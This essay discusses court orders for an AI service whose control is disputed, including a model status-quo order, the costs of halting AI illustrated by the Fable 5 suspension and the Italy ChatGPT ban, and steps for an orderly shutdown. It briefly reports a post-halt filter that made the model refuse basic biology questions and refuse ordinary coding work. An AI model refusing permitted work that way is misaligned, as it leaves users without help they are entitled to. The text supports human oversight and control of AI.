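Keeping the gold in the vault preserved it, but the delay also kept money from people who needed it. Earthquakes killed more than 6,000 people in Venezuela in June 2026, and in August the government and parts of the opposition agreed to seek the gold together to pay for rebuilding. Maturana (2026) reports in *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* that the Bank of England was still waiting for a legal ruling. In late October the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, was still demanding the gold's return (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026).

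Citgo is one of the largest oil refiners in the United States, so it could not simply be put in storage while control of it was disputed. Venezuela's state oil company owns it through two Delaware companies. In February 2019, Guaidó's appointees to the oil company's board replaced the directors of all three American companies. The ousted directors sued in Delaware on June 25, asking the court to declare that they were still the rightful boards. The Delaware Court of Chancery decided the case, *Jiménez v. Palacios* (2019), 38 days later. The judge held that the US president's recognition of Guaidó bound the court, so it had to treat Guaidó's appointments to the oil company's board as valid. The judge did not decide exactly who sat on the three American boards, because the ousted directors had not yet had a chance to dispute the paperwork.

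Citgo went on refining oil throughout. Argus Media reports that since 2019 it has operated under a board that the Venezuelan opposition appointed and the US government vetted. It also seems to have kept its value. *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026) describes a mining company's request that a Delaware court cancel the forced sale of Citgo's parent for $5.9 billion to pay Venezuela's creditors. The company cites Citgo's recovery and a $12.13 billion bid. It has a reason to stress the higher figure because it wants the auction reopened, but nobody would bid billions for refineries that had stood idle for seven years.

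A contested AI is much more like Citgo than like the gold, but a ruling on it will probably take longer. The Citgo ruling was quick because the president had recognized one side, and no president recognizes one board of an AI company. The judge therefore needs an order that applies until the ruling. Courts mainly use three kinds. They can put a neutral operator in charge, let the existing managers continue within limits, or let the business run and hold only the money it earns.

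### Putting in a neutral operator

In late August 2022 the main water plant in Jackson, Mississippi, failed after flooding, and more than 150,000 people lost safe running water. On November 29 the US government sued the city under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and the federal judge Henry Wingate approved an order that the city, the state health department and the federal government had already negotiated. It worked as follows:

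1. The parties agreed on a manager, Ted Henifin, an engineer who had run a large sewage utility in Virginia.
2. The order gave Henifin control of the water system's operations, contracts and money, while the city remained the owner.
3. It also gave him a list of priority repairs and a budget.
4. The lawsuit paused while he worked, and he reported to the judge regularly.

The water system kept running, and Henifin could make decisions that the city had been unable or unwilling to make. But the city council later opposed his plan to raise water bills, and he was still in charge in 2025 under an order that had called his role interim.

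For an AI, the judge would choose an operator with experience of running such services and have the host give that person the owner's login. Staff would then report to the operator, who would also take over the bank account and the contracts with the host and any outside model supplier. The engineers would keep their jobs and take instructions only from the operator. At the end of the case, the operator would hand everything to the winner, along with a record of each change.

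Jackson is only a partial guide, because the dispute there was about whether the city could run the water system safely, and nobody else claimed to own it. The parties also agreed on Henifin, whereas two boards suing each other may each reject every name the other suggests. The judge would then have to choose from a short list, probably with advice from the host.

### Letting the managers carry on within limits

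A company has to keep trading while a Delaware judge decides who sits on its board, so the judge often issues a status quo order, a kind of ordinary-course order. Such suits are usually brought under section 225 of the state's corporation law, which the ousted Citgo directors used. One side asks for the order soon after the suit begins. The judge works out who is actually running the company and usually lets them continue, without deciding whether they have the right to. The order bars exceptional acts, such as selling a major asset, issuing new shares, changing the bylaws or taking on heavy debts. If the managers want to do one of these things, they give the other side several days' notice, and the judge settles any objection. The order normally ends when the judge decides the case. The injunction in the Fifth Circuit's Texas-Ohio case, which froze the disputed shares while the company carried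 on, had a similar purpose.

For an AI, the judge could let the support staff and engineers keep working but forbid them to retrain the model or give it new powers. This is cheaper than a neutral operator, since the court need only appoint a nominee to answer questions about doubtful cases. It depends on outsiders knowing about the order. After the 2019 ruling, the ousted Citgo directors tried to issue instructions in Citgo's name that would have released company property to the oil company in Venezuela. Willkie (2020), the law firm that represented the winning side, says it obtained emergency sanctions against them. A warehouse manager or cloud host can't tell from the letterhead whether the sender is still a director, so each needs a copy of the court's order before the first doubtful instruction arrives.

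### Paying in only what the AI earns

An oil company that drills on someone's land usually owes the owner a royalty, a share of what the oil sells for. If two families both claim the land, the company can keep pumping, which matters because a neighbor's well may be draining the same field. Texas law lets the company withhold the royalty, without owing interest, while title is in dispute. The company can also pay the money into court and ask the judge to decide which family should get it.

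The US Supreme Court's 1939 decision in *Treinies v. Sunshine Mining* supports doing something similar with a company's shares. When Amelia Pelkes died in 1922, she left 30,598 shares in a mining company, which her estate's inventory omitted because they were considered worthless. By 1934 her daughter was suing for half of them. A Washington state court held that the shares belonged to Pelkes's widower, and an Idaho state court held that half belonged to the daughter. Facing inconsistent judgments, the company filed for interpleader over the disputed half, 15,299 shares, and "the dividends accrued and accruing thereon", as the federal district court in Idaho put it in *Sunshine Mining Co. v. Treinies* (1937).

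When it filed, the company deposited only the dividends, which came to more than $500 according to a dissenting judge in the Eighth Circuit's Kitzer case. The Supreme Court accepted jurisdiction and treated the deposit, along with the company's discharge from the case, as good proof that the company did not care who won.

The case is respectable authority for letting a stakeholder begin by depositing what an asset has earned, but for little more. The Supreme Court did not discuss whether dividends alone were enough, and the clearest account of the facts is in a footnote to a dissent. The claimants wanted the shares and the income, and neither asked the court to let them run the mine. If two boards want to direct an AI, depositing its earnings protects the money but does not settle who directs it.

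It also matters which earnings go to the court. A dividend is what a company pays out after meeting its costs, so depositing it does not starve the mine. If an AI's operator deposited everything that customers paid, it couldn't pay for the servers. Suppose a service has these monthly accounts:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments from customers | $900,000 |
| Computing | −$380,000 |
| Staff | −$270,000 |
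| Everything else | −$50,000 |
| Surplus to pay into court | $200,000 |

Over 18 months, the registry would receive $3.6 million. But the board that controls spending could raise its friends' salaries by $200,000 a month and leave nothing to deposit. A royalty is harder to avoid because it depends on sales. If the judge ordered the company to deposit 15% of what customers paid, the court would receive $135,000 a month whatever the salaries were. But if sales fell to $700,000 in a month and costs stayed the same, the company would have no surplus and would still owe the court $105,000.

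Depositing the surplus therefore makes sense when a neutral operator controls the service's spending or the budget is fixed. Depositing a share of sales is better when one of the boards controls the spending, as long as the company can ask the judge for relief in a bad month.

### A model order

These orders can be combined. The draft below, which no court has issued, is for a company whose two boards are suing each other and whose AI agent answers customers and issues refunds. It lets the existing staff carry on, bars exceptional acts and sends the surplus to the court registry.

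1. The operating staff named in Schedule A will keep running the AI. They will take instructions about it from neither board, and will refer any instruction they receive to the nominee.
2. The staff will keep serving existing users and performing the tasks in Schedule B, with the same tools, data and spending limits as on the date of this order. They will repair faults, replace failed machines and install security fixes.
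3. Nobody may retrain the model or otherwise change its weights. Nobody may copy the weights to a machine outside Schedule C. Nobody may put the AI to a new use that could seriously harm people or commit the company to spending more than $10,000. Nobody may change the logs, safety filters, approval limits or list of people with access.
4. If the staff doubt whether an act is allowed, or want permission for one that clause 3 bars, they will ask the nominee and copy both boards. Either board may object within two business days. The nominee will decide on the next business day, and either board may then go to the judge. The act will wait until this is over.
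5. To stop an attack or serious harm, the staff may act first, even if clause 3 would forbid it, but they may not copy the weights elsewhere. They will tell the nominee and both boards within 24 hours, and will reverse the change if the nominee tells them to.
6. By the tenth of each month, the company will pay into the court registry what customers paid in the previous month, less costs within the budget in Schedule D.
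7. Every Monday, the nominee will send both boards the same report of outages, spending, new kinds of task, requests for approval and decisions.
8. This order will end after 60 days unless the judge renews it, and in any case at judgment. Clause 3 will remain in force for ten days after that.

The schedules should be part of the order itself, because Federal Rule 65, which governs injunctions, requires an order to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, without referring the reader to another document. If a judge told a company only to "continue routine business", an engineer who retrained the model could claim, perhaps sincerely, that retraining was routine. Under the same rule, an order binds the parties, their officers, agents and employees, and others who actively work with them, but only if they have actual notice of it. The host should therefore get a copy on the first day, with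 any trade secrets removed.

The expiry date stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent through neglect. Sixty days is longer than the Delaware judge needed for the first Citgo ruling, so a quick case might finish within one term. The extra ten days keep either board from copying the weights the moment the order lapses, and give the losing side time to ask for a stay if it appeals.

Here is how the draft would treat some ordinary requests:

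| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer an existing customer in Portuguese | Goes ahead |
| Fix a flaw that lets strangers read orders | Goes ahead |
| Sign up 400 new customers | The nominee decides, and could give standing permission for normal growth |
| Retrain the model because it has become rude | Waits for the nominee, though the staff could ask for a change to its standing instructions sooner |
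| Move the weights to a cheaper data center | Waits for the nominee, who should probably send it to the judge |
| Let the agent negotiate with suppliers | Waits for the nominee if the deals could exceed $10,000 or the task is not in Schedule B |

Some services would need different terms. A fraud detector may need retraining every week to keep up with criminals, so the judge could allow scheduled training on the same machines and require the staff to keep each old version. If a company rents its model from an outside developer and the developer retires it, refusing every change would end the service, so the nominee would have to choose the closest replacement.

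### How the order could go wrong

A board that already runs the AI gains from an order to carry on as before. Its staff stay in place and customers get used to dealing with them, while the other board has to sue from outside. Citgo shows how long this advantage can last. Padgett (2026) reported in *Venezuela ends opposition oversight of its US-based national oil subsidiary Citgo* on September 10 that the Venezuelan government had moved to end the opposition's role. Five days later, Mason (2026) reported in *Venezuela* that the US Treasury had blocked the change. In October the national oil company's lawyer told an American appeals court that it was still working on new boards (Ciudad CCS's *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU*). American policy explains much of this, but the directors who took control first, in 2019, had also been running Citgo for more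 than seven years.

The draft reduces the advantage by letting neither board instruct the AI and by sending the surplus to the court. The judge could also bar either board from paying its lawyers with company money unless both can. Staff who owe their jobs to one board may still favor it, so only an early trial can remove the advantage entirely. The nominee should look for signs that the arrangement has begun to favor one board. For example, that board may start hearing about outages before the Monday report, or staff who were close to the other board may begin to leave. If the surplus shrinks while sales hold up, someone is probably spending the money before it reaches the registry.

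Finding someone with enough skill is harder. Many engineers know how to run a water plant, so Jackson could bring in an experienced outsider. Far fewer people can run a leading AI model, and most of them work for its developer or for a competitor that would want to see inside it. For a frontier model, there may be no qualified operator who is truly independent.

This is a good reason to start with the existing staff and give the nominee only a veto. For technical questions, the nominee could hire an engineer from the host or a university under a duty of confidence, and the company could pay key staff a bonus for staying until judgment. Many more people could run a more ordinary AI service, such as one built on a rented model.

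The court will need warning if the nominee can't handle the job. A nominee who approves every request within minutes is probably not reading them. If security fixes pile up, or the nominee relies on one board's engineer for every decision, the judge needs to get the nominee technical help or choose someone else.

The word "routine" may be the hardest to apply. A refinery turns crude oil into fuel every day, so everyone can recognize when it is doing something else. An AI agent might use the same software to handle a lost parcel, a complaint in Korean and a request to plan a customer's wedding, all in one morning. A list of permitted subjects would soon be out of date.

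Schedule B should define routine work by what the AI can do to the world rather than by subject, so that the staff do not have to ask about every unfamiliar subject. They can treat a new task as routine if it stays within the tools, data and spending limits in place on the day of the order, and if someone could undo its effects before a hearing. Planning the wedding is routine if the agent only makes suggestions, but booking the venue is not if the deposit is non-refundable.

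One $40 refund is routine, but 10,000 of them in an afternoon cost $400,000, so the schedule needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each refund. The AI's work may also change gradually, with each new task only slightly different from the last. To check for this, the nominee could read a random sample of 50 tasks every week and compare them with a sample from before the dispute, taken from the copied logs. If the tasks are changing quickly and nobody is asking for approval, the staff have stopped treating anything as doubtful. The schedule is too narrow if they are sending the nominee 200 requests a day, and the service may soon become very slow.

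The judge should decide in advance what to do if these signs appear, and should collect the names of possible neutral operators. If the cause is bad drafting, a new schedule is enough. If one board is secretly directing the staff, the judge should switch to a neutral operator. If nobody suitable is available and the AI has begun to do harm, the court may have to stop part of it.

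## What halting an AI costs, and how to stop it in order

A halt stops some or all of an AI's work until the court decides the dispute. A simple formula gives its rough cost:

cost of a halt = days × (value to users − value from substitutes) + damage from interrupted tasks + restart cost

The value to users is what a day of the AI's work is worth to them, minus the cost of running the machines. Substitutes are what they can use instead, such as an older model, a competitor's product or human staff. An interrupted task does damage if, for example, the AI has canceled a customer's hotel but not yet booked the new one. The restart cost includes the engineers' time, the backlog and the customers who have left for good.

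Take again the AI that answers 3,000 customers a day, and suppose each answer is worth $4. If the company can fall back on an older system whose answers are worth $3, a 30-day halt might cost this much:

| | With the older system | With no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 answers, at a loss of $1 or $4 each | $90,000 | $360,000 |
| Damage from interrupted tasks | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Restart cost | $25,000 | $25,000 |
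| Total | $130,000 | $400,000 |

The substitute matters most in a long halt. A one-hour halt loses only 125 answers, so almost all of its cost comes from interrupted tasks and the restart. Each new halt incurs those costs again. With the older system available, five three-day halts would cost $245,000, compared with $85,000 for a single fifteen-day halt.

The daily loss usually falls early in a halt, because people learn to use the substitute. Meanwhile, the restart cost rises, because some of them sign contracts with another supplier.

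When a court holds a fund, the rival claimants are the ones who wait for the money. Interest makes up for most of the delay, and they can settle if waiting becomes too expensive. When an AI is halted, most of the loss falls on customers, who are not represented in the case and receive no interest. The two boards may be slower to settle because others bear much of the loss.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

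In June 2026 the US government's export-control order, mentioned earlier, halted a leading model that many people were using. The halt was well documented and much like one a judge might order, though the order came from the Commerce Department and nobody disputed who controlled Anthropic.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

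The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers had no notice. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight, when the models were already off. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

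An order aimed at some users therefore stopped the service for all of them. A judge could easily make the same mistake by barring an AI from acting for "supporters of the first board" when the software can't identify them. Before signing, the judge should ask the host whether it can carry out the order as written, and what else will stop if it can't.

The order did leave good substitutes. Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming problems, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Competitors' models were also available.

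*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured what programmers lost when Fable 5 was suspended, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers there propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and the change becomes part of the project when someone merges it. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, from before the suspension until after it ended. To see what would probably have happened without the suspension, Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

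The Fable users switched almost at once. The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% now named Opus 4.8. Yet their work barely changed. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), so the true difference may have been zero. Including pull requests that named no model, each programmer opened 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

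For these programmers, the first part of the formula was small because Opus 4.8 could do most of what they wanted. Hua found something similar at five ordinary upgrades in 2026, when programmers who moved to a newer model did not get more of their work merged. If a court halts a company's newest model, leaving the previous version running may spare customers most of the loss, provided that version is safe and the two boards are not also disputing control of it.

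The study can't show that the halt was harmless. Programmers merged their own pull requests in 95% of the sample, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. Hua could not measure time saved, so someone who needed an extra hour to reach the same result would look unaffected. Above all, these people had used Fable 5 for only three days. A company that had spent a year building its products around a model would have found the switch harder.

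Some people outside the dispute said they had lost a great deal. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported three days into the suspension that roughly 100 security leaders wanted the government to reverse it. They argued that it took a tool away from people who protect computer systems while China's Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model. They offered no measurement of the harm, and Anthropic's own tests partly undercut their case. In those tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the report that alarmed the government. But those flaws were simple, and defenders may have wanted Fable 5 for harder ones.

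### What came back on July 1

The restart was gradual. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a chosen group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, but customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

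Fable 5 also came back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique that had worried the government over 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The service was worth less to these users after the halt than before it, and the restart cost should include that loss.

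Many users did not return. In the two weeks after access came back, only 26.9% of the pull requests in Hua's Fable group named the model, about a third of the earlier share. The suspension may not be the main reason, because Anthropic had released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on June 30 and planned to charge extra for heavy use of Fable 5. Still, a board that regains control of an AI may not get all its customers back.

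The threat of a second halt can also reduce a service's value. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. A court that halts an AI should tell customers what would lead it to do so again, because otherwise cautious customers will leave.

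### Italy without ChatGPT

Researchers studied an earlier halt, in 2023. On March 31 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until April 28. ChatGPT was four months old, and far fewer people relied on AI than do now, so the results are mostly useful for showing how hard such losses are to measure.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by around 50% for the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 programmers and compared the four working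 days after the ban with four in the week before. It found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days.

The economists suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. That was plausible in 2023, but it is a poor guide to current models. Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, or get to ChatGPT through a virtual private network that made them appear to be in another country.

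In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over a longer period, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italians' productivity fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Beginners' productivity fell most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

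The studies' different lengths probably explain part of the disagreement. A programmer can spend four days finishing work already under way, so the loss appears later, when the programmer would start something new. The two teams also counted different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether someone did anything of a given kind on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up new projects, saved changes and pull requests. The longer study is more relevant to a court because a dispute over control will rarely end in four days.

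The effect on share prices was larger. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated that Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost around 9% of their value during the ban, relative to less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies fared worst. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so the fall probably includes more than the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT. The prices of exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which suggests that investors were worried about future regulation as well as lost work. The paper found no significant change in the value of the Italian market as a whole.

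They also found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. They repeated this result in a later peer-reviewed article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. The drop in forecasts is closer to a direct measure of lost work. A halt can also affect people who never used the AI, as it did here by leaving investors with fewer forecasts to read.

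### Outages that last a few hours

Ordinary breakdowns provide many more cases, and nobody chooses their timing for legal or political reasons. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study in which three accounting researchers in Singapore examined eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, although another article from SMU, the researchers' university, puts the fall at about 6%. Volume began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage. The researchers concluded that investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest news, not to place orders.

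Trading volume is a weak measure of harm because an investor who trades two hours late may lose nothing, and one who avoids a bad trade gains. The half-hour delay is more useful because it suggests that people can finish their current work without the AI but struggle when the next task arrives.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, provides newer evidence on a much larger scale, combining a registry of 5,868 AI outages in 2025 and 2026 with the public records of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain on which automated programs compete to profit from brief price differences, and its records show when traders release new programs and when existing ones trade. The number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, was still about that low two days later, and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs kept trading as usual.

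These traders were using AI to write programs that ran without it. A program competing for a trade has to act within milliseconds, and a large AI model can take several seconds to answer a question, so the model could hardly have been making the trades itself. The halt delayed new programs but didn't stop the ones already written, and the rebound suggests that much of the delayed work was done later. The blockchain doesn't show which AI service a trader used or whether the trader switched to another, so the effect on traders left with no AI may have been larger.

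A judge who is considering a halt should therefore find out whether customers use the AI to build things or need it every time they serve someone. A software company whose coding AI stops can keep selling last month's software, but a company whose AI answers the telephone has nobody to take calls. Even in customer service, some of the benefit may last for a while. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

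None of these events removed every AI tool at once. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers, gives a rough idea of how much work might be lost if that happened. Together, three generations of AI tools led programmers to save 180% more code changes but ship only 30% more releases. If programmers who lost all the tools went back to their old pace, they would save 64% fewer changes and ship 23% fewer releases. The drop in releases is the better guide, since users want finished software. But 23% could be too low for a company that has stopped hiring programmers because it expected to have the AI.

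### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Stopping an AI that is already running has effects of its own, though a judge who halts one may feel that this favors nobody. The gold in the Bank of England can give that impression, because it stayed safe when left alone. AI researchers have had to think carefully about what "doing nothing" means.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind met the problem while trying to stop AI agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to fetch something. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), they proposed a penalty for actions that make other situations impossible to reach, as breaking the vase does. To calculate it, they needed a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the one the agent produces, and they considered three.

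The first candidate for the baseline was the state of the world when the agent started. It worked badly because it penalizes the agent for changes the agent did not cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In one of the team's test environments, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and the agent may take the sushi away to keep the world as it was.

The inaction baseline is instead the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase on a belt is about to fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues also tested a stepwise baseline,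 which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done.

Alexander Turner and colleagues used a similar comparison in a method called attainable utility preservation. Their agent has a main goal and a set of other goals that it doesn't pursue. For each of those other goals, it estimates how well it could do after taking an action, *a*, and how well it could do after doing nothing, written ∅. The penalty grows with the size of the differences:

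penalty = sum over the other goals of | Q(state, *a*) − Q(state, ∅) |

Q is the agent's estimate of how well it could achieve a goal from there. An action has a small penalty if it barely changes the agent's ability to do other things.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in court. The fair comparison is the stepwise one, between halting the AI today and letting it continue today, with customers as dependent on it as they now are. Compared with a world in which the company never launched its AI, a halt seems harmless because it puts customers back where they were, but some of them have closed their call centers since the launch.

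Even that comparison works only if the AI has a safe way to do nothing. In the simple grid worlds researchers often use for tests, an agent that does nothing stands still, which usually does no harm. But a car whose software does nothing at 65 miles an hour keeps moving and soon crashes.

Engineers of automated cars therefore plan for a minimal risk condition. SAE International's vehicle standard J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. To reach it, the car may have to signal, change lanes, find a shoulder and turn on its hazard lights, and at the higher levels of automation it has to do all this without a human driver. Stopping dead in a tunnel would be much more dangerous.

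Stopping a car out of caution can cause trouble when hundreds of cars do it at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Some also requested confirmation from the company's remote staff before crossing. Checking with staff is sensible at a single broken light, but during the outage the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

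According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so most of them got through. The figure does not show how long the others blocked the road or how the delays affected other drivers. Waymo later said it would give its cars information about power failures so they could cross more decisively.

The same bottleneck could appear in a dispute over an AI. If a judge tells 1,000 copies of an agent to stop and ask the nominee whenever they are unsure, and the nominee is a single lawyer, she may receive more questions in an hour than she can read in a month. Customers will be left waiting for their tasks, even though each copy has behaved cautiously. The operator should find out how many questions the nominee can handle and stop the agents in groups small enough for her to keep up.

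### Stopping in order

An orderly halt can avoid much of the damage from interrupted tasks. The operator carries it out, and the nominee settles doubtful points. For a customer service agent, the halt might take a few hours.

1. **Stop new work.** The operator turns away new requests and tells customers where else to go. It also cancels scheduled jobs, since an agent that seems to have stopped on Friday may have left itself a task for Monday morning. If new work keeps arriving, the next step never ends.
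2. **List the tasks in progress.** The agent can supply a list, but the operator should check it against the payment system, the outgoing mail and the logs. Agents can also start other agents, whose tasks belong on the list too.
3. **Finish or reverse whatever cannot stay half done.** Database programmers have long followed this rule. A bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another, and the database either completes both steps or undoes the first.
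4. **Hand over urgent tasks.** A named person receives each one, with a short note on what the AI has done, what remains and when it is due.
5. **Save the logs and the state of the system.** The operator lodges a copy of the final log and its hash, and records the model version, standing instructions, permissions and unfinished tasks.
6. **Switch off, then check.** The operator cancels the agent's credentials and watches for an hour or so to see whether anything is still sending messages or spending money.
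7. **Test the restart.** The operator starts a copy that can't reach customers or bank accounts and confirms that it works. It is much better to discover a missing file now than on the day of judgment.

The third step needs the most judgment, because some tasks can't simply be undone. An agent can cancel an unused hotel booking, but it can't unsend an email. Software engineers handle this with a compensating step, which repairs the effect of an action that they can't erase. For an email that promised the wrong refund, this would be a correction and perhaps an apology. Here is how an operator might sort some typical tasks:

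| Task in progress | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent is answering a question about opening hours | Finish the answer |
| It has approved a $40 refund and not yet paid it | Pay it |
| It has moved half of the customer records to a new database | Return to the old database, after checking for new records |
| It has canceled a flight and is looking for another | Give the case to a person at once |
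| It is halfway through a sales report | Save the draft and stop |
| It is paying a supplier that only one board approved | Hold the payment and ask the nominee |

The last task is different because finishing it could decide part of the dispute. Reversing it might too, if the first half was signing a contract. In such cases the operator should do as little as it can and tell both boards.

The time an AI is given to shut down should depend on the work it is doing. Kubernetes, a program that many companies use to run services on large numbers of machines, by default gives software 30 seconds' warning before forcing it to quit. That is enough to finish answering a web request, but an agent two days into a job may need an hour to leave its work in a usable state. The order should still set a deadline, because a board that benefits from the delay could keep finding more tasks to finish first.

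Sometimes there is no time for all seven steps. If the AI is sending private records to strangers, the operator should first cut off the access it is using to do harm, such as outgoing email, and then stop everything else in order. Suppose an orderly halt takes two hours and avoids $15,000 in losses from interrupted tasks. If the AI is likely to do more than $15,000 of harm in those two hours, the operator should switch it off at once and repair the half-finished tasks later.

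Customers need time to adjust when an AI is halted. During the Fable suspension, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool and automated process that might call the model, even indirectly. The law firm also told them to check any substitute against their own policies and promises to customers before sending work to it, and to record when access stopped and what replaced it. Even two days' notice from a court would help, unless the AI is so dangerous that running it for two more days would do more harm than stopping it without notice.

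The real restart should be gradual too. Passwords may have expired and prices may have changed. After a month, 90,000 requests could be waiting, many of which people have already handled, and an agent that worked through them all might pay thousands of refunds twice. The operator should close the stale requests first and give each payment a unique number, so that the bank refuses duplicates. It can then send the AI perhaps 5% of new requests, compare its answers with those from before the halt, and increase the share if they match.

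### When to halt anyway

Halting an AI can be worth a large financial loss if the wrong controller might do harm that no later judgment can repair. A board that controls the AI for one afternoon could publish the weights, release customers' medical records, or remove the safety filters and sell access to criminals. If the other board wins six months later, the court can award damages, but it can't make the records private again. A careful halt mostly causes delay and inconvenience, and the company or the losing board may be able to compensate customers for that.

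The judge can compare the two risks with a simple rule:

halt when chance of harm × size of harm > cost of the halt

In the earlier example, a 30-day halt with a substitute cost $130,000. If leaving the AI in the wrong hands could cause $50 million of harm, the halt's cost equals the expected harm when the chance of that harm is 0.26%, or about 1 in 385. No one can measure the chance that precisely, but the judge only needs to decide whether it is clearly above or below 1 in 385. With no substitute, the halt would cost $400,000 and the threshold would rise to 1 in 125.

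The chance of harm must include only harm that the halt would prevent. If a fired engineer already has a copy of the weights, halting the company's copy does not stop him from using his. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5, since its tests showed that weaker models, all still available, could find the same flaws. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little of the harm that the government feared from that technique. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, although it also reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government's best reply is that it could not have known this on June 12. That would justify halting the model for a few days while experts checked the report, but a 19-day halt needs a stronger justification.

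American judges already use this kind of reasoning when someone asks for an injunction before trial. In American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit expressed it as a formula in which a judge should grant the injunction if P × H₁ is greater than (1 − P) × H₂. P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff without an injunction, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant with one. Posner multiplies the defendant's harm by 1 − P because harming the defendant is a mistake only if the defendant deserved to win.

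This discount shouldn't apply to an AI's customers, because they lose the service whichever board is in the right. The judge should count their whole loss. The Supreme Court's decision in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008) allows this, because it requires judges to consider the public interest as well as the hardships to the two sides.

A more troubling objection is that the rule rewards exaggeration. If a board that wants the AI stopped describes a $1 trillion catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $1 million, more than the cost of either halt in the example. The judge should ask for a specific account of who would cause the harm, how, and with which of the AI's powers. If the account depends on the other board acting against its own interests five times in a row, the chance is probably far below one in a million. But some AI systems could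 help someone cause enormous harm, so the judge can't dismiss every frightening claim. An independent expert should test the claim quickly while the operator suspends the power in question.

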